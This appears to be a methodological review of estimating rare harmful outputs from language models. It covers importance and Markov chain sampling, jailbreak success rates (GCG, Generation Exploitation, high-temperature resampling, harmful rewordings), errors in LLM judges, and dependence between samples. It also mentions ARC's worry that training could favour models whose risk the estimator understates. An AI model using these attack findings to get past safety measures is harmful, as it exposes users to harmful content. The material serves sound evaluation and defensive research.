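*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories. It estimates how often a 100-token continuation of one story opening would be very hard to read, or have an unusually high or low probability. Using about 400 million tokens for each property, its sampling chain reached probabilities orders of magnitude below what plain sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. The paper's conference page reports that eight million generations produced samples of text estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion attempts.

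Dorman and colleagues consider their estimates in the far tail likely to be correct only to an order of magnitude, because doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by nearly their full value. The change was often comparable to the half-width of the confidence interval, so bias was a large part of the error. Longer chains would reduce both bias and variance, while more chains would reduce only the variance. Some strongly tilted chains also got stuck on highly repetitive text.

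Dorman and colleagues recommend a score that varies gradually and correlates with harm, such as a count of suspicious words. If the score is a yes-or-no harm verdict, every proposal gets the same score and is accepted until the chain finds a harmful answer, so the search is no better than plain sampling. The final estimate can still use the judge's verdicts, but if some harmful answers contain no suspicious words, the chain will rarely visit them. Those answers then cause the same problem as the leaks in the earlier example.

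This budget was for one prompt. Repeating it for 1,000 prompts would take 400 billion tokens.

### From single tokens to estimates without samples

Work on rare language model outputs began with a simpler problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to zero and asked how often a random input would make a small model output a particular token. Each input then has a fixed output, so its $p(x)$ is 0 or 1. The target is an ordinary average, so estimating it introduces no nested bias.

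Wu and Hilton measured the tokens' probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, using about four billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, was more accurate than activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the tail from it. The best methods of both types beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton note that single tokens are an unrealistic safety concern, because a developer could filter them out.

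An earlier study adjusted its estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring the methods, partly because many of the estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have those probabilities in practice. On that study's benchmark, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, had a lower bias than activation extrapolation. But activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, and it scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

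Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is more interested in methods that don't need to find a harmful example. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, so importance sampling fails, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

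Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. They track an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers, the method sometimes took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. The advantage was even larger for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, with about as much computation as $N$ samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than $1/N$ with a relative error under 30%.

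These were simple networks with random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem. ARC eventually wants to train models until their estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. This would create a selection problem of its own, because training would favour models whose risk the estimator understates. ARC therefore says the estimator must be robust to adversarial pressure.

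### Who can use these methods

Unlike direct sampling, most of these methods need access that outside evaluators lack. Importance sampling requires token probabilities from both the tested model and a related model, and Angell and colleagues also needed the tested model's weights to make the related model. Logit path extrapolation needs both models' scores for every possible next token.

Developers, who usually decide whether to release a model, have all the access they need. They can also account for the deployed system's filters by counting an answer as harmful only if it passes them. Markov chain sampling needs only completions, so Dorman and colleagues expect it to work through a standard interface. The interface would have to let the evaluator fix the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for related models that need only this ability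 and the tested model's token probabilities.

Outsiders can also check some of a developer's estimates by sampling. If a developer reports a harm probability of 0.01 for a prompt, they can sample 10,000 answers and measure it to within about 10%. If the reported probability is one in ten million, finding no harmful answers in 10,000 would be almost no evidence for it, because that result would also be likely if the true probability were a hundred times higher. But two or three harmful answers in that sample, confirmed by a human reader, would be strong evidence that the estimate was far too low.

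## Where the views part

Researchers who prefer different methods usually agree on the mathematics but start from different assumptions about what to measure, what resources a new prompt requires, how often the judge errs and whether repeated answers count as new attempts.

### One attempt or many

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. The reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, which searches for text to append to the request. For Generation Exploitation, the original researchers drew 392 answers per request (eight at each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but for GCG they drew only one answer. A prompt with a 0.01 probability of harm per answer yields at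 least one harmful answer in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures lowered the probability of harm for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly higher.

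In an extreme case, 20 of 100 prompts always produce harm and the other 80 never do, so the success rate is 20% whether each prompt gets one attempt or 49. If all 100 prompts instead have a harm probability of 0.2, one attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, but 49 attempts almost always produce at least one harmful output.

Repeating the same request is therefore a strong attack. Sampling 50 answers at temperature 2 to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study gave a success rate of 83% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably ask that any new attack scored on its best of $k$ attempts first beat plain resampling.

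They also distinguish two ways of reporting the best of several attacks. One takes the highest success rate on the prompts the attackers used to develop the attacks, and the other measures the chosen attack on new prompts. The first figure includes the selection effect by definition, and it is a biased estimate only when used to predict success on new prompts.

The right quantity to report depends on the threat, so no experiment can decide it. A developer who worries about ordinary use needs the average harm rate, and one who worries about a persistent attacker needs the success rate within a stated number of attempts, $k$. Publishing the number of harmful answers and the number of attempts, $M$, for every prompt would let readers calculate the average and the success rate at any $k$ up to $M$.

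### More prompts or more answers

When new prompts are free, one answer per prompt is best for the average harm rate. Now suppose each prompt costs as much as $c$ answers. Write $B$ for the variance of $p(x)$ between prompts and $W$ for the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, the variance of a single answer within a prompt. If the total budget is worth $T$ answers, it covers $N=T/(c+M)$ prompts, and the variance of the estimate is

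$$\frac{c+M}{T}\left(B+\frac WM\right)=\frac1T\left(cB+W+BM+\frac{cW}{M}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $M$. Setting the derivative $B-cW/M^2$ to zero gives

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{cW}{B}},$$

or one answer if this is below 1. The best $M$ is larger when prompts are expensive, when single answers are noisy, and when prompts resemble one another.

$W/B$ is 100 in the earlier Beta(1, 99) example, where the average harm probability is 1%, but only 2 when harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

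| Cost of a prompt, in answers | Best $M$, Beta(1, 99) | Best $M$, even spread | Variance at $M=1$ relative to the best, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 3,200 | 450 | 95 |

At the earlier price of $84 per million answers, 100,000 answers cost $8.40, which is little to spend on a prompt written by an expert. A rewording by a language model costs about as much as one answer. Both sides can therefore be right about their own prompts. The exact $M$ matters little near the optimum. For the expert's prompts in the Beta example, using 1,000 answers each would raise the variance by only 4%.

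This rule applies only to averages. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* finds that an unbiased estimate of a non-linear quantity can need several answers per prompt even when prompts are free, because one part of the noise is inversely proportional to the square of the number of answers per prompt.

The rule also treats prompts as independent draws but doesn't define what counts as a new prompt. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change a harm probability by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, its estimated harm probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful of 25 rewrites. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about one in eight million and 0.28.

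Selection inflates these numbers somewhat, although the overall increase was still large in the fresh answers described earlier. Some rewrites also changed the meaning of the request, which may account for part of the measured shift. For example, one original was a request for help with a credit card dispute in order to "trick" a shop, and the rewrite left out the word "trick".

Even so, a precise rate for one wording can be a poor guide to how often the request produces harm across its wordings. Suppose one of 25 wordings has a harm probability of 0.19 and the rest have almost none. Ten thousand answers to one of the safe wordings would probably reveal nothing, while four answers to each of the 25 would include at least one harmful answer 57% of the time. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times succeeds about 4% of the time, but one who picks a wording at random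 for each of 100 attempts succeeds 53% of the time.

Angell and colleagues could detect most of these shifts only because importance sampling can measure very low rates. Four answers per wording would not reveal a change from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the experiment does not show that a few answers per wording are enough.

A pilot run could settle the matter for a given evaluation by sampling several requests, several wordings of each and several answers to each wording, then estimating the variance at each level. The cost rule still holds within a request, with $c$ as the cost of a rewording and $B$ as the variance between wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) did something similar for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so its plan used every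 question before adding wordings. This roughly halved the error. The result may be different for harmful requests, since their wording seems to matter so much.

### Whether the judge is accurate enough

Suppose a prompt has a true harm rate of 0.0001, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. As $M$ grows, the measured rate approaches 0.0011, eleven times the true rate. At about 1,100 answers, the judge's bias is as large as the sampling error. At 100,000, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.0009 to 0.0013, so the extra answers have only narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

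If the error rates are known, a simple correction exists. Let $s$ be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags. The measured rate $r$ and the true rate $p$ then satisfy

$$r=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to model judges. The formula is linear in $r$, so it adds no nested bias when $s$ and $f$ are known, but it does not remove the noise from the false flags. In the example, measuring the true rate to within 10% takes about 11 million answers, compared with one million for a perfect judge.

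In practice the evaluator has to estimate $f$ from answers that people have labelled harmless. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues implies that the evaluator would need about 400,000 such labels to reduce this part of the error alone to half the true rate. Having people read the flagged answers takes far less work. A million answers would produce about 1,100 flags, roughly 100 of them correct, and counting the correct ones does not require an estimate of $f$.

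People who read only the flagged answers will not find harm that the judge missed. If they also read 30,000 random unflagged answers and found no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed harm would still be 0.0001, as large as the rate being measured.

Published error rates for judges are much higher than one in 1,000, and the balance between false flags and misses varies. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10 harmless ones, out of 270 answers. The paper reports these errors as 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 answers. Its reported precision implies that the judge missed about 13% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless ones. In *Locating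 and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge made five false flags and no misses on 97 answers, but it overcounted heavily in one unusual test condition.

These samples contained many harmful answers, and probably many borderline ones. Plain refusals must be much easier to judge. In the 10,000-answer experiment by Angell and colleagues, the judge flagged no answers for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If it had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers to every request, the chance of a request getting no flags would have been less than one in 20,000. Judge errors seem to cluster on particular kinds of answers, which is less serious for an average than for a maximum.

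*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied the answers that judges are most likely to get wrong. The researchers ran several attacks on four models, kept the answers that one judge had flagged, and collected 6,642 human labels. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, other judges' accuracy was often close to chance. One judge was right on only 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

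These accuracies apply only to the answers left after the first judge removed the easy refusals. They are still relevant to rare harm, where almost the whole estimate comes from flagged answers. The first judge was the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, which Angell and colleagues also used, so some of the answers they counted as harmful may be false flags.

Adding more judges may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on answers that all the other judges had misjudged.

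An apparent false flag can also come from a mistake in the reference label. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on factual errors. Human reviewers checked 25 apparent false flags and found that none were actually false. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different error from the one the researchers had planted. That result may not hold for harm, but it is a reason to review disagreements before counting them as judge errors.

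Clustered errors distort the worst-prompt rate most. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true harm rate of 0.0001. For 999 of them, the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The last prompt asks for crime fiction, and the judge wrongly flags one in 20 of its harmless answers. With a large $M$, the evaluator will almost certainly select that prompt and report a rate of about 0.05. Correcting with the average error rate lowers this only to 0.049. Sample splitting does not help, because the judge will wrongly flag fresh answers to that prompt at the same rate.

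The prompt with the highest measured harm rate may be a harmless question. In a published set of "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate the relevant policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A model that always answers a harmless question like this has a measured harm rate of 1 on it, so someone should read the highest-ranked prompts as well as the flagged answers.

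Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true harm rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models.

The correction formula can make this worse if the evaluator estimates the judge's error rates on one model and uses them for another. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid on new data if a verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly correct (or, here, harmful). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested cases where that condition fails. The formula divides any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models by $s-f$, so a weak judge magnifies it. On biology questions, one judge's $s-f$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38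 for another's, and using a shared correction produced a confident but wrong ranking of the two models.

Fiedler got better results in simulations with a method that uses human labels on outputs from each tested model. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this method more efficient. The extra labels reduce the savings from using a model judge, but they are the only way to check whether the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

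A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) called two judges ten times per answer and found that the verdicts never changed at temperature zero. At temperature 1, the share of prompts judged harmful on all ten calls fell by 15 to 54 percentage points, though each test used only ten prompts. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable but doesn't correct systematic mistakes.

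### Whether repeated answers are new attempts

The formulas for $M$ assume that the answers to a prompt are independent draws from the same distribution. Software settings can break this assumption without producing an error message.

One such setting is the random seed, the number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option that fixes the seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable even above temperature zero. With that option, a hundred requests with the same prompt and seed all return the same answer. The evaluator should use a different seed for each attempt so that the answers can differ, and record each seed so that the experiment can be repeated.

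Caching, which stores answers to avoid paying for them twice, can have the same effect. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a cache that includes the repetition number when it looks up a stored answer, so each repetition gets its own. An older version of Inspect's documentation describes an option that turns this off.

Duplicates leave the average harm rate unbiased but give the maximum much more upward bias. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with a harm probability of 0.01 and 100 answers each, the largest estimated rate averages 0.055. If each prompt has only ten distinct draws, each recorded ten times, that average rises to about 0.21. Duplicates are easy to check for by comparing the texts, though short refusals will often match by chance. Long answers sampled at an ordinary temperature almost never should.

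Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services give varying answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, where every answer should be identical and every $p(x)$ should be 0 or 1. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the company sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the server's calculations change with the number of requests it handles together. When the company removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical.

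Chouldechova and colleagues also saw harm rates strictly between 0 and 1 at a setting that should have removed all randomness. These rates partly reflect server conditions, which may be the same for answers collected at the same time. Evaluators who want to measure these rates should spread their requests over different times and server loads, and not treat the rates as estimates of the harm rate at an ordinary temperature.

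Pooling answers from several temperatures creates a different problem, because the resulting harm rate may average over settings that no single user encounters. In *The Instability of Safety*, which tested four temperatures, the share of prompts with inconsistent verdicts at a single temperature rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as the temperature increased.

Prompts can be dependent too. Many test sets insert different requests into a few jailbreak templates, and if one template works, it may work for most of its requests. If each template contains $g$ prompts and a share $\rho$ of the variance in harm rates lies between templates, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

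$$1+(g-1)\rho.$$

With 20 templates, 50 prompts per template and $\rho=0.3$, this factor is 15.7, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 64 independent ones. Adding templates can make up for this loss, but sampling more answers per prompt cannot.

Dependence between prompts also affects forecasts of the worst new prompt. If 1% of prompts exceed a threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent new prompts will exceed it. If the 100 prompts are instead 25 wordings of each of four requests, and all wordings of a request have the same harm rate, the chance is only 4%. For real rewordings, the chance falls between these two figures, because wording changes harm rates so much. An evaluator can account for this dependence in error bars by resampling whole requests or templates instead of single prompts.
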